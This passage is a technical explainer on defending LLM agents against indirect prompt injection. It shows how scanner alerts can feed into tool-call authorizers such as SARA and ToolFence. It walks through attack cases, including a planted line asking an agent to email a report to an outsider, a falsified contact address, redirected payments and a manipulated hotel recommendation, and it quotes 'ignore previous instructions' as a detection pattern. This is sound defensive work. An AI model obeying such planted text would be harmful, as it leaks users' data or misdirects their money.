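# Using prompt-injection alerts in tool-call authorization for LLM agents

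## How injected text leads to a tool call, and where it can be stopped

An LLM agent is a large language model with access to tools, which are external functions that search a drive, read a mailbox, send an email or make a payment. Some of these tools bring in text written by strangers, in web pages, incoming mail and shared files. That text enters the same context the model uses to choose its next step, so an attacker can plant instructions in a page or file and hope the agent follows them. This is called indirect prompt injection, and it does the most harm when the agent's tools can change or disclose something.

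Developers can check for prompt injection at two points. A scanner is a classifier or model that examines text for injected instructions and raises an alert, either a plain yes or a score above some threshold. An authorizer is a rule system, a model or a person that allows or refuses each action before it runs. A system with both still needs a policy for how an alert about a piece of text should affect the decision on an action that the agent proposes several steps later.

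### The agent loop

The model emits a tool call, which is a structured request consisting of a tool name and arguments. Code outside the model performs the operation and returns the result, called the tool output, to the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this exchange, and OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same one for OpenAI's models. An agent repeats the exchange until the task is done.

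Take an example from *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026), the paper that introduces an authorizer named SARA. A user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. With typical office tools, the run might go like this:

1. The application gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools.
2. The model proposes a search of the drive. The application runs it and returns a list of files with their identifiers.
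3. The model proposes to read the file that matches best, and the application returns its text.
4. The model looks up Alice in the contacts and gets her email address.
5. The model proposes an email with Alice's address as the recipient and the file's identifier as the attachment. The application sends it and returns a confirmation.
6. The model tells the user that the report is on its way and makes no further calls.

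The search, the reading and the lookup don't change anything outside the agent, but sending the email is a side-effecting call that nobody can undo.

Suppose the document in step 3 also contains a request to send a copy to an outside address. The request enters the context along with the report's figures. If the model follows it, the run contains one more email call, which uses the same tool and attachment as the call to Alice and differs only in the recipient.

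The SARA paper represents a run as a sequence (U, c₁, O₁, …, cₜ, Oₜ), where U is the user's request, each c is a tool call and each O is the output that follows it. The attack enters through some O and takes effect through a later c, possibly after several ordinary steps.

The agent could not do its job if outside text had no influence on its calls. The legitimate email depends on the file's identifier and Alice's address, which the user never typed and which both came from tool outputs. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* therefore distinguishes runtime information that supplies a missing detail in the user's task from runtime information that expands the task. The file identifier supplies a missing detail, while the outside address adds a recipient the user never mentioned.

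In computer security, a program that misuses its privileges on someone else's behalf is called a confused deputy. The term goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a compiler with permission to write in a system directory. A user named the billing file in that directory as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had one authority from its user and another from the system and could not keep them separate. An agent is in a similar position when it has access to the user's mailbox and a stranger's text supplies the recipient.

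In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that an LLM can be fixed as Hardy's compiler could. A database engine can treat a value strictly as data, but an LLM only predicts the next token from all the text so far and enforces no boundary between data and commands. On this view, some injections will always get through to the model's decisions, so designers should rely more on deterministic limits on what the system can do than on keeping malicious content out. This is an argument for having an authorizer, though a scanner still helps by lowering the odds of an attack.

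### What the scanner sees

A scanner sits between the tools and the model. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) examines a setup in which the scanner screens every tool output before it enters the context. When the scanner raises an alert, the deployment either drops the output or stops the task and asks a person. In the quarterly-report run, it would screen the file list, the document, Alice's contact entry and the mail tool's confirmation. It would therefore screen the planted line before the model could act on it. A scanner is also easy to add, because neither the model nor the rest of the agent has to change.

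Most scanners receive only the text, not the user's request, although Liu also tests LLM judges that receive both. The later calls also do not exist yet at this point in the loop, so a scanner cannot determine whether the model will follow the planted line or which recipient will appear in the email.

The missing request matters because instructions in outside text are often harmless, and sometimes the task depends on them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that tells the visitor to log in first, and adds that the same instruction deserves more trust in the official part of a page than in a customer review. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026), a paper on another authorizer, describes a website that emails a one-time code and instructs the recipient to enter it on a confirmation page. An agent logging in for its user has to follow that instruction.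 A scanner that in effect detects instructions rather than attacks will therefore flag a lot of harmless text.

A large model used as the scanner handles meaning better than a small classifier, but it still has to read the same hostile text as the agent. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* cites earlier work in which injected text manipulated LLM detectors too. David C is wary of simpler filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker has endless ways to reword a request.

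### What the authorizer sees

An authorizer sits between the model's proposed call and the tool. In the ToolFence paper's notation, the model proposes a set of calls Cₜ at step t, and a controller lets only a subset Eₜ ⊆ Cₜ reach the tools. The controller can compare the concrete values in a call with the request. In the example, the call would email an attachment to an outside address, but the request names only Alice. The controller can refuse this call without detecting the injection in the document, and wording that manipulates the model doesn't help the attacker unless it also influences the controller.

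How much the authorizer can do with those values depends on how closely it checks them. A rule that approves tools by name can't stop the extra email, because the user's task needs the email tool. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 17% of its benchmark's test cases, the tools required for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

Checking a tool call's arguments helps, but their values alone may not show whether the call is authorized. The ToolFence paper describes a case where a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, while an attacker's message from another source gives a different account. Both payments use the same tool and amount, and the user's request contains no account number to compare against. To tell the payments apart, the authorizer needs provenance, a record of where each value came from, to check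 that the account number came from the bill.

Some attacks don't produce any tool call that an authorizer would have reason to refuse. Debenedetti and colleagues mention a case where a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and text planted in one hotel's listing tells the model always to choose that hotel. The agent makes only the searches it would have made anyway, but its recommendation is manipulated. Planted text that led the agent to misquote the report's figures in the email to Alice would be nearly as hard to catch, because the tool, recipient and attachment would all be correct.

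### Why neither answer settles the other

Whether a text contains an injection doesn't determine whether the tool call that follows is permitted. Suppose a user asks an agent to email a report to Alice, and a document the agent retrieves contains an injection. If the agent then makes exactly the call the user asked for, that call is permitted, and an authorizer that refused it because of the alert would let an attacker block the user's work. An agent that has read only clean documents can also confuse two people called Alice and try to send the report to the wrong one. That call is not permitted, even though the scanner correctly raised no alert.

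*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* uses the formula Induced(c, O) ⇏ Permitted(c) to state that a tool output leading to a call does not make the call permitted. The one-time code example shows that it does not make the call forbidden either. The paper accordingly defines a violation as the execution of a call that the user's request, together with the legitimate steps so far, does not permit, regardless of the text in the tool output.

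An alert may still help an authorizer decide an unclear case, because an unwanted email is presumably more likely in the next few steps once a planted line has entered the context. How much the alert helps depends on how often the scanner is right and how much the authorizer could already work out from the call.

### How researchers count successes and failures

Five measures appear throughout the literature. To illustrate each with invented counts, suppose testers run the quarterly-report task 100 times with a clean document and 100 times with the planted line in it.

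| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of injected texts that the scanner flags | It flags 80 of the 100 planted documents: 80% |
| False-positive rate | Share of harmless items that a check flags or refuses | The scanner flags 4 of 400 harmless tool outputs: 1% |
| Attack success rate | Share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal | The outside address gets the report in 12 of 100 planted runs: 12% |
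| Benign utility | Share of user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present | Alice gets the report in 90 of 100 clean runs: 90% |
| Utility under attack | Share of user tasks that the agent completes with an attack present | Alice gets the report in 70 of 100 planted runs: 70% |

A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing which items it counts. Each clean run here produces four tool outputs, so 100 runs produce 400. If four of those outputs trigger false alerts, each in a different run, and every alert stops the task, the false-positive rate is 1% of outputs but 4% of tasks. Liu reports both figures for this reason and counts a task as blocked if the scanner flags any of its outputs. Routine text can trigger a false alert, as when one scanner in Liu's tests flagged a banking tool's message that a password had been updated. For an authorizer, the natural items to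 count are calls, so refusing 2 of 100 legitimate emails to Alice would be a false-positive rate of 2%.

Detection rate and attack success rate also measure different things. The scanner in the table missed 20 planted documents, yet only 12 attacks succeeded. The model may have ignored some of the planted lines, and an authorizer may have refused some of the emails. The SARA paper does not count an attack as successful if the call is refused or if the agent never executes the malicious plan.

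Debenedetti and colleagues count a run toward utility under attack only if the agent solves the user's task without adversarial side effects, while the formula in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* counts any run in which the user's task succeeds. If Alice got her report in 70 of 100 runs, and the outside address also received a copy in 5 of those 70, utility under attack is 65% by the first definition and 70% by the second. A reader comparing papers should check which definition each one uses and look at utility alongside any attack success rate, since an agent that refuses every call has an attack success rate of zero.

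### Four benchmarks

AgentDojo, from Debenedetti and colleagues, tests agents in four simulated settings (an office workspace, Slack, a travel agency and a bank) and combines 97 user tasks with 27 attacker goals to make 629 attack cases. Code checks the final state of the environment, for example whether money moved, which avoids using an LLM grader that could itself be manipulated by the injection.

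Li, Wen and colleagues built AgentDyn with the same design, using 60 user tasks and 560 attack cases in shopping, GitHub and daily-life settings. Each task requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party, so a defence cannot do well by ignoring all third-party instructions.

τ-bench, by Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tests customer-service agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, with an LLM playing the customer, a written policy to follow and a score based on the final state of the database. It contains no attacks, which makes it a source of harmless tool outputs, and Liu adds injections to its product names to measure detection as well.

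*Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIPIA, a benchmark that plants instructions for 250 attacker goals in the material for five tasks: answering questions about emails, web articles, tables and code, and summarization. It grades the model's written response and involves no tool calls, so it can test a document scanner but not a tool-call authorizer.

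The sizes of these test sets vary from paper to paper. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 combinations of user task and attacker goal in AgentDojo, while the SARA experiments use 882 combinations for each wording of the attack. The SARA paper lists 141 harmless tasks for AgentDyn, while the benchmark's own paper lists 60. Results for the same benchmark may therefore come from different sets of cases.

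## Ways an alert can affect a later tool call

The system can respond to an alert by removing the flagged text before the model reads it, in which case the authorizer receives no information about the problem. It can instead store the alert and use it only when the agent proposes a risky call, or include it as evidence in every authorization decision. A developer can also leave the injection detector and the authorizer unconnected.

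The table applies six designs to the quarterly-report task, in which the document contains a planted request to send a copy to an outside address. The alert affects the authorizer more directly with each row from the first to the fifth, and has no effect on it in the last.

| Design | What the system stores | How long it lasts | What it attaches to | If the scanner misses the planted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
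| Drop the output or stop the task | Nothing except a log entry | One step | The whole tool output | The model reads the line, and the authorizer has to catch the extra email |
| Remove the passage | The cleaned text | As long as the text stays in context | The passage | The line stays in the text, and the authorizer has to catch the extra email |
| Warn the model | A note in the agent's context | As long as the note stays in context | The output or passage | The model reads the line with no warning |
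| Store the alert and review later calls | A flag outside the model | Until the session ends or a rule clears it | The session, the passage or an argument value | No review takes place, and the extra email goes out |
| Add the alert to a review that always runs | A flag or score that the authorizer can look up | Until the last call it could affect | The session, the passage or an argument value | The review takes place without the extra evidence |
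| Keep the checks separate | Nothing shared | Not applicable | Not applicable | The authorizer makes the same decision as it would after an alert |

### Dropping the output or stopping the task

The simplest design, which Liu examines, keeps flagged text from reaching the model. AgentDojo's baseline detector and the scanner layer of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source guardrail system, both use it. If a planted instruction to send an extra email never reaches the model, the agent has no reason to propose that email, so the authorizer has nothing unusual to decide.

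The harm from a false alert depends on which output the scanner flags. If it wrongly flags the report, the agent may still finish the job, because the email needs only the file's identifier, which came from the search. If it wrongly flags Alice's contact entry, the agent has no address to send the email to. Liu counts both cases as lost tasks, which slightly overstates the harm in a run like this one.

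*Beyond Pattern Matching* (Munirathinam, 2026) describes a more flexible version called the Tool-Result Boundary Gate, part of the open-source detection library prompt-shield. The gate intercepts each tool output before it enters the context, runs several kinds of detector on it, and sorts any finding into one of nine attack families. For each family or tool, the operator chooses whether to block the output, flag it with metadata, or sanitize it by quoting it. An operator could block suspicious web pages but only flag suspicious files from the company's own drive. Munirathinam warns that false alerts silently break the agent's work, which operators find harder to notice than blocking too little.

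Flagging with metadata can mean sending the metadata to the model as a warning, to the authorizer as evidence, or only to a log.

### Removing the suspect passage

*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (Yu, Cheng and Liu, 2026) describes a way to keep the useful part of a document instead of dropping all of it because of one line. In its main method, ParseData, an LLM states before each tool call what data it expects, in what format and within what limits. The LLM then extracts only matching data from the output. For Alice's contact entry, it would extract an email address and leave out any free-text notes.

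This works badly when the agent needs a long text in full, as it does when it summarizes an email. For that case Yu and colleagues add CheckTool, which tests what a text makes a model do:

1. The system shows the tool output to an LLM and watches whether the LLM proposes a tool call.
2. If it proposes none, the system treats the output as safe and passes it to the agent.
3. If it proposes a call, the system treats the output as potentially malicious. It can return an error to the agent instead of the output.
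4. Alternatively, it gives the LLM the output again, along with the name of the triggered tool, and tells it to delete the parts that caused the call. The agent receives what remains.

A report of sales figures should trigger no tool calls, but the line planted in it would probably trigger an email call. The LLM would then delete that line before the agent reads the figures. Because the alert depends on the model's behaviour, the attack's wording doesn't have to resemble any known example.

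CheckTool measures whether a text induces a tool call. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* argues that this doesn't determine whether the call is permitted. The website's instruction to fetch a one-time code would also induce a call, so CheckTool might delete it even though the user's task needs it.

On AgentDojo, Yu and colleagues found that using CheckTool alone hurt performance on ordinary tasks, much more with one model than another. Benign utility fell from 61.9% to 53.6% with gpt-oss-120b, and from 83.5% to 42.3% with qwen3-32b. They attribute the larger drop to qwen3-32b's deeper reasoning, which more often led it to mistake normal data for a trigger and delete something essential. Average attack success fell to about 1% on all three models they tested, but that average includes attack-free runs, which count as zero.

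The method also misses attacks that change only a value. In Yu and colleagues' example, a user asks the agent to send a payment to Doctor John, and injected text gives the attacker's address as Doctor John's. The text contains no request to call a tool, so CheckTool raises no alert. A false address in Alice's contact entry would also raise no alert, and the agent would then propose exactly the kind of email the user requested.

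Once the system has cleaned a document, the authorizer has no sign that the document was ever suspect. If the document contained two planted lines and the LLM deleted only one, the authorizer would treat a tool call caused by the remaining line like any other call. A developer can avoid this by keeping the alert as well as cleaning the text.

### Warning the model

With a warning, the model still reads the whole document, along with a note from the application that the text may contain instructions from an outsider. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses a probe that works roughly like this. In the quarterly-report run, the agent could still use the figures and might ignore the request for a copy.

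The alert influences the authorizer only through what the model proposes next. Because of the weakness David C describes, the alert is just more text for the model to weigh against the injected text. In long tasks, if the application summarizes the context to save space, the summary may omit the alert but keep a plan that the injected text influenced.

### Storing the alert and reviewing later calls

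Storing the alert as a flag outside the model is safer than warning the model, because the planted text can persuade the model to ignore a warning but can't stop a program from reading the flag. When the agent later proposes a call with side effects, the program finds the flag and sends the call for review. SARA, the authorizer in *When Tool Outputs Become Commands*, takes this approach.

*LivePI* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, describes a defence with a similar mechanism. The defence inspects the output of each tool call and updates records that last for the session. If the session has touched sensitive resources, the defence can apply stricter treatment to later tools that move data. It does this by taint propagation, in which a mark on some data spreads to whatever the data influences. Here the mark records contact with sensitive material, but an injection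 alert could also set one.

The developer then has to choose what the flag attaches to. A session-wide flag is easy to implement, but after one suspicious document, every later email would go to review, including emails unrelated to that document.

Attaching the flag to an argument value is more selective. The outside address appears in the flagged document, so the program can match it to the recipient of the extra email and ask for a review. Alice's address came from her contact entry, so her email can go out as usual. But this check would miss a planted line that made the agent send Alice another file from the drive. The file's identifier came from the clean list of search results, so no value in the call would match the flagged text, even though that text caused the call.

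A flag on the passage would cover that case if the program could determine which later calls the passage influenced. It usually can't do this with any confidence, because an LLM combines everything in its context when it chooses a call. A cautious system therefore has to treat everything the agent did after reading the passage as possibly influenced by it, which brings back most of the drawbacks of a session-wide flag.

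Flags also have to expire, and the end of the session is a natural limit unless the agent has saved notes from the suspect document to its long-term memory. Those notes can carry the planted line into a new session that has no flag, so the flag should stay attached to the notes. Prompt-shield instead keeps a running score for each source of text. In Munirathinam's test, ten scans just below the alert threshold made the library block a later text from the same source, even though that text scored lower. The running score affects later scans instead of later tool calls, but a developer could also use it to decide how long to distrust a source.

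The main weakness of this design is that it depends on detecting the injection. If only an alert starts a review and the detector misses the injection, nobody examines the extra email.

### Adding the alert to a review that always runs

Here the authorizer checks every side-effecting call, even if the scanner hasn't raised an alert, but an alert makes it stricter. For example, it might normally allow emails to anyone in the user's contacts and ask the user about everyone else. After an alert, it might ask about contacts and refuse everyone else. If the planted line triggered an alert, the authorizer would ask the user before allowing the email to Alice and would refuse the email to the outside address.

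The software library ai-tool-guard implements much of this. According to its *Injection Detection*, the library gives each tool call a suspicion score from 0 to 1. If the score is at or above a threshold (0.5 by default), the library denies the call, sends it to a person for approval, or only logs the score, depending on the developer's setting; the default is to log. A call that scores below the threshold must still pass the library's argument checks and policy rules.

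However, the library calculates the score only from the call's arguments, not from the tool outputs that led to the call. Its built-in detector checks the arguments for patterns that suggest an injection and uses the weight of the strongest match. An argument that contains "ignore previous instructions" scores 0.9, and one that fetches a web address scores 0.4, which is below the default threshold. The extra email in the quarterly-report run contains an ordinary address and a file identifier, so it would probably score 0. A developer can replace the detector, but the replacement also receives only the arguments, so it would have to look up any alert about the document in a shared store.

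### Keeping the two checks separate

Many systems have only a scanner or only an authorizer, or have both but don't connect them. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, the documentation for a check in its Guardrails library, describes two checkpoints. At one, an LLM examines whether each proposed call fits the user's goal. The other examines what the tool returns. Research on authorizers usually covers only the calls, as in the recent examples ClawGuard and ToolFence.

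#### ClawGuard

In *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), the agent's own LLM drafts a set of rules from the user's request before the agent calls any tool, so no tool output can influence the draft. The rules list permitted and forbidden tools, shell commands, file paths and network destinations. The user can edit the rules before confirming them, but a fixed set of rules from the operator always takes precedence.

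For each proposed call, ClawGuard extracts the relevant details, marks each one as allowed, forbidden or ambiguous, and applies the most restrictive result to the whole call. An ambiguous call goes into an approval queue, and the agent pauses to wait for the user's answer. ClawGuard blocks the call if the user refuses or doesn't answer before a timer runs out.

ClawGuard doesn't use alerts about injected text in tool outputs. It redacts passwords and other secrets from those outputs and sends heavily disguised shell commands to the queue, but neither step checks for injections. The nearest thing to an injection scan is an LLM judge that inspects each skill, a reusable package of instructions and scripts, before its first use. Munirathinam lists ClawGuard among the systems that scan tool outputs before they return to the context, but Zhao and colleagues' description of it doesn't support this.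 They argue that tool outputs are often too long and varied to inspect exhaustively, so they put the control at the tool call.

An alert could still be useful in the approval queue. ClawGuard drafts its rules before the agent looks up Alice's address. If the deployment checks recipients' domains, both the email to Alice and the one to the outside address could end up in the queue. The user would see two similar questions, and a note that the outside address appeared in a flagged document would help the user tell them apart.

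The queued calls include a fair amount of ordinary work. In tests on web, operating-system and coding tasks without attacks, Zhao and colleagues found that refusing every queued call reduced the agent's task completion to 87.4% of its original rate. Allowing up to three approvals per task raised this to 95.1%.

#### ToolFence

ToolFence, from Li and colleagues, combines a language model with fixed rules. An isolated LLM reads the user's request and the trusted descriptions of the tools and writes a list of capabilities. Each capability names a tool, the effect it may have, how many times the agent may use it, and where each sensitive argument must come from. Some arguments must match a value in the request, while others must come from a particular field in a particular tool's output.

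A program without an LLM checks every proposed call against this list. For the quarterly report, the list might permit one email, with a recipient from the contact lookup and an attachment from the drive search. The program would reject the extra email because its outside address came from the document. The extra email would also exceed the limit if the email to Alice had already gone out. Tool outputs can supply the values a capability requires but can't create new capabilities.

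If the agent needs a step that the list omits, a second isolated LLM reviews the proposal. If it approves, ToolFence adds a capability limited to the task, and the agent has to propose the call again so that the program can check it. Removing these additions lowered utility under attack from 44.3% to 35.8% with Llama3.3-70B on a benchmark of mixed attacks.

ToolFence doesn't use injection alerts either, and Li and colleagues leave combining it with detectors to future work. Such a combination might help if an attacker has changed Alice's address in the contact entry. The false address has the right provenance, so ToolFence would allow the email. An alert about the contact entry would be a reason to treat the address as suspect despite its approved source, but the scanner would have to recognize a false address, which CheckTool could not do.

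### Whether a probabilistic score belongs in authorization

Some security practitioners object to any design in which a scanner's score affects what an agent may do. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. The quarterly-report agent has all three. Vendors claim their guardrails catch 95% of attacks, but Willison calls that "very much a failing grade" in web application security. In September 2025 he said the same of 99%, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. Liu's results support the concern because the attacks tested didn't target a specific detector, and Liu expects attacks that do to lower detection rates further.

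The objection is strongest against a system that treats a clean scan as a reason to allow a tool call. If the authorizer skips its usual check whenever the scanner finds nothing, an attacker who gets past the scanner also gets past the authorizer.

A developer can avoid this with a simple rule: an alert may narrow the agent's permissions, but a clean scan must never widen them. To put it more precisely, rank the possible outcomes as refuse < ask < allow. Let v(c) be the authorizer's verdict on a call c without any scanner, and let k be the most permissive outcome that the scanner's result leaves open. Without an alert, k is "allow". After an alert, k is "ask" or "refuse", depending on the policy. The final verdict is

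final(c) = min(v(c), k).

When the scanner misses an injection, k is "allow", so the final verdict is v(c). A miss therefore doesn't let through any call that the authorizer would refuse on its own. If the authorizer would refuse the email to the outside address, it still refuses after a clean scan. If it would allow the email to Alice, an alert can change the final verdict from "allow" to a question.

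The rule only partly resolves the objection. If the authorizer would otherwise allow the outside email, an alert might stop it, but the email is sent if the scanner misses the injection. Protection then depends on a probabilistic score, and Willison's point about determined attackers still applies. The developer therefore has to set v(c) at a level that would be acceptable without a scanner. A team that removes approval prompts because it has installed a scanner has widened permissions, even if its code follows the formula.

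Narrowing also lets attackers block the email to Alice by planting a conspicuous fake injection. If the system responds to an alert by asking the user instead of refusing the call, the user loses some time but can still send the report.

By this standard, an injection alert can be safer than some of the ways authorizers already use LLMs. ToolFence's judge, for example, can add permissions, so its errors can let an attacker do more. Li and colleagues report that attackers who spread instructions across several records can make a malicious step look necessary, and the judge may then approve permissions that are too broad. An alert that can only lower a verdict cannot broaden permissions in this way.

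### Which designs obey the rule

Dropping the output follows the rule as long as the authorizer treats the remaining calls as it normally would. A document that scans clean enters the context, as it would have without a scanner.

After an LLM removes a passage from a document, the authorizer should trust values from the cleaned document no more than values from the raw one. Otherwise, the scan would widen the agent's permissions. Yu and colleagues describe the cleaned content as safe to return to the agent, but the LLM that cleaned it had to read the attacker's text and could have missed something.

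A warning to the model is allowed under the rule because it changes no permissions. A label saying that a document has passed a scan is riskier, since it may lead the model to follow instructions that it otherwise wouldn't. The authorizer would still decide any given call the same way, but it would have more bad calls to block.

Reviewing later calls after a stored alert can follow the rule or break it, depending on the system it replaces. If the agent previously ran every call unchecked, adding reviews after alerts only narrows its permissions. If every side-effecting call was previously reviewed, limiting reviews to sessions with an alert breaks the rule, because a clean scan now lets the extra email skip review. Developers may want to make that change to save time and money on reviews.

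A review that always runs can also follow the rule by taking the stricter verdict, as in the formula. But an LLM judge that receives the scanner's score as one of several inputs may treat a low score as evidence that a call is safe, and approve a call it would otherwise refuse. To prevent this, the developer can show the judge alerts but never clean results. When there is an alert, the developer can run the judge both with and without it and take the stricter verdict.

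The order of the checks can also cause a violation. ai-tool-guard runs its injection check before its policy rules, and according to its documentation, a flagged call never reaches those rules. If this also applies when the developer has chosen human approval, a person could approve a call that a policy rule would have refused. An attacker would then benefit from making a forbidden call look suspicious. Running the policy rules on every flagged call and keeping the stricter result would prevent this.

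Separate checks always follow the rule because the scanner's result is never an input to the authorizer's decision. But the authorizer also can't use an alert when it would help, such as when Alice's contact entry contains a suspicious address and the call otherwise looks normal.

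## A worked design: SARA, where an alert triggers review

A developer who wants to store an alert and review later calls has to decide what raises the alert, what it attaches to, which calls it affects and what the review checks. SARA, short for Separating Action Induction from Runtime Authorization, has a rule for each. In August 2026, *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* described SARA as leaving tool outputs unaltered and using only the user's request, the tool descriptions, the outputs and the proposed calls, so it doesn't need access to the model's hidden reasoning.

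SARA keeps four records for each task and clears them when the task ends.

| Record | Contents | How it changes |
|---|---|---|
| K, the contract | What the user authorized | Fixed at the start |
| S, the state | CLEAN or EXPOSED | Can switch once, to EXPOSED |
| F, the action origins | Actions and values that outside text has proposed | Only grows |
| H, the history | Calls that were allowed and succeeded, with their outputs | Only grows |

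### The contract

SARA first builds a contract from the user's request U:

K = Contract(U), where each item is kⱼ = (eⱼ, operationⱼ, scopeⱼ, Σⱼ).

Here e is a type of effect the user permits, the operation is what the agent may do, the scope covers the objects and recipients the operation may involve, and Σ holds any argument values the user supplied. For "find the quarterly report and send it to Alice", one item might permit disclosing information by email, with the report and Alice as the scope.

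The contract limits what the agent may do but doesn't list the steps. AuthGraph, the system in *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), plans more in advance by deriving an authorization graph from the user's prompt and the tool catalog. It then compares the agent's run with that graph. SARA's looser contract suits tasks whose steps nobody can predict, but it leaves more for the later review to judge.

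### What the Action Probe looks for

After each tool output, a component called the Action Probe examines the text. It receives the output Oₜ and the list of available tools 𝒯, but not the user's goal, and returns three things:

(zₜ, Qₜ, Mₜ) = Probe(Oₜ, 𝒯)

- The label z is ACTIONABLE if the text alone would be enough to prompt a model to make a specific tool call. Otherwise it is STATIC.
- Q contains the tool actions that the text proposes.
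- M contains argument anchors, each of the form (τ, p, norm(v)): a tool, the position of an argument, and the proposed value in a standard format.

The planted request to send a copy of the report would be labeled ACTIONABLE. Q would contain the email action, and M would contain an anchor linking the outside address to the recipient field. Alice's contact entry also contains an address but no proposed action, so it would be labeled STATIC and produce no anchor. Text that urges an action without enough detail to match a tool can still be ACTIONABLE, with Q and M left empty.

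Like CheckTool, the Probe tests whether a text induces a tool call, but SARA leaves the text in place and only records the proposed call.

### Proposing an action and being malicious

The Probe doesn't try to decide whether a text is an attack, which is a separate question from whether the text proposes an action.

| Text in a tool output | Proposes an action | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| "Send a copy of this report to" an outside address | Yes | Yes |
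| "Enter this one-time code on the confirmation page" | Yes | No |
| A false address in Alice's contact entry | No | Yes |
| Sales figures | No | No |

In the AgentDyn paper, Li and colleagues argue that most instructions in third-party content are harmless and help with the task. If so, an ACTIONABLE label is weak evidence of an attack, and a system that refused every tool call after such a label would fail at many ordinary tasks. SARA therefore uses the label only to start a review.

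*AgentWatcher* (2026) describes a monitor for the harder question of whether a text is an injection. Its LLM receives the user's task, the outside text, the agent's response and a list of rules. Under one rule, an instruction isn't an injection if it leads to a tool call that the task needs. Under another, content is benign if it comes from a source the task names, so instructions in an email from Alice are acceptable when the user asked the agent to read that email. The second rule is risky because, if taken literally, it would make the planted line in the quarterly-report example benign, since that line is inside the report the user asked for.

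*Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain et al., 2026) tested AgentWatcher on 24 constructed cases, each with an action the user had authorized and a similar one the user had not. When the outside text agreed with the user's request, the monitor flagged 4 of the 24 authorized actions and 21 of the 24 unauthorized ones. When the text conflicted with the request, it flagged all 48. Conflicting text is suspicious whatever the agent does next, so the flag no longer distinguished authorized actions from unauthorized ones. SARA's Probe would probably react to much of the same text, but its alert triggers a review of the particular call.

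Ahad and colleagues also examined a score that measures how much a proposed action depends on outside text compared with the user's request. They kept the action the same and changed only whether a detail, such as the account number for a transfer to Alice, came from the user or from a legitimate tool. Getting the detail from the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. On average, this harmless change moved the score further than replacing the action with an unauthorized one did. The cases were constructed, so they don't show how often the problem arises in practice, but they support designing SARA not to refuse a call just because outside text influenced it.

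### CLEAN and EXPOSED

Every task begins in the CLEAN state. The first ACTIONABLE label switches it to EXPOSED:

Sₜ = EXPOSED if zᵢ = ACTIONABLE for some i ≤ t; otherwise Sₜ = CLEAN.

At the same time, SARA saves what the text proposed. F starts empty and grows with each ACTIONABLE output:

Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁ ∪ {(Qₜ, Mₜ)} if zₜ = ACTIONABLE; otherwise Fₜ = Fₜ₋₁.

Neither record resets during the task, because an agent may act on a planted line several steps after reading it. In effect, SARA combines a flag on the whole session (S) with flags on particular argument values (the anchors in F). The agent may still use a flagged value if the user's request independently supports it.

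The state determines which calls get a full review:

| State | Proposed call | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| CLEAN | Any call | Runs without full review |
| EXPOSED | Any call with side effects | Full review |
| EXPOSED | A read or query that uses a tool named in F, with arguments that the request and contract don't settle | Full review |
| EXPOSED | Any other read or query | Runs without full review |

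The third row covers cases where outside text tells the agent to look something up. Such a read changes nothing by itself, but it could fetch material for a later harmful call.

### Evidence from earlier calls

A reviewer that accepted only values from the user's request would refuse the email to Alice, because the user never typed the file's identifier. SARA therefore keeps a history of calls that were allowed and succeeded:

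Hₜ = {(cᵢ, Oᵢ, ℓᵢ) : i ≤ t, Allow(cᵢ) and Success(cᵢ)}

The label ℓ indicates what a result can be used to support later. Reads that skip review in the EXPOSED state get the label DATA_ONLY. Their results can fill in a detail of something the user authorized, but they can't establish a new recipient, amount or permission. All other successful calls get GOAL_BOUND, which lets their results serve as evidence for later steps and argument values.

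Under this labelling, results from calls made in the CLEAN state get the stronger label, even though those calls also skip review. If the Probe misses a planted line early in a task and detects another one later, the review will treat results from before the switch as good evidence, including the line the Probe missed.

### What the review checks

A reviewed call runs only if it has three kinds of support:

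Auth(c) = G(c) ∧ C(c) ∧ A(c)

G, or goal support, requires the operation, its target and its scope to fall within the contract K. C, or chain support, requires the objects that the call depends on to come from successful earlier steps that served the task. A, or argument support, requires an acceptable source for every argument. SARA puts each argument into one of four classes:

- USER_BOUND: the user's request or the contract determines the value.
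- HISTORY_BOUND: a successful chain of calls for the task produced the value.
- SAFE_DEFAULT: the value is a default that doesn't expand what the user authorized.
- UNSUPPORTED: the value has no acceptable source.

SARA refuses a call if any of its arguments is unsupported. It returns the refusal and the reason to the agent, which can then try another approach. Refused calls add nothing to H, and neither do plans that the agent merely states.

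The formula's three terms rest on semantic judgments, such as whether an earlier search "served the task". In ToolFence, by contrast, a program compares the proposed values with a fixed list. SARA can handle steps that no one anticipated when writing such a list, but its review can be wrong.

### No-History-Promotion

The history can make a planted value look legitimate. Suppose a user asks an agent to send the report to the company's auditor but doesn't give an address. The report contains a planted instruction to send the audit copy to a particular address. The agent then searches the mailbox for the auditor and finds an older message from the attacker with the same address. The search was a reasonable step and it succeeded, so the address now appears to have a legitimate source.

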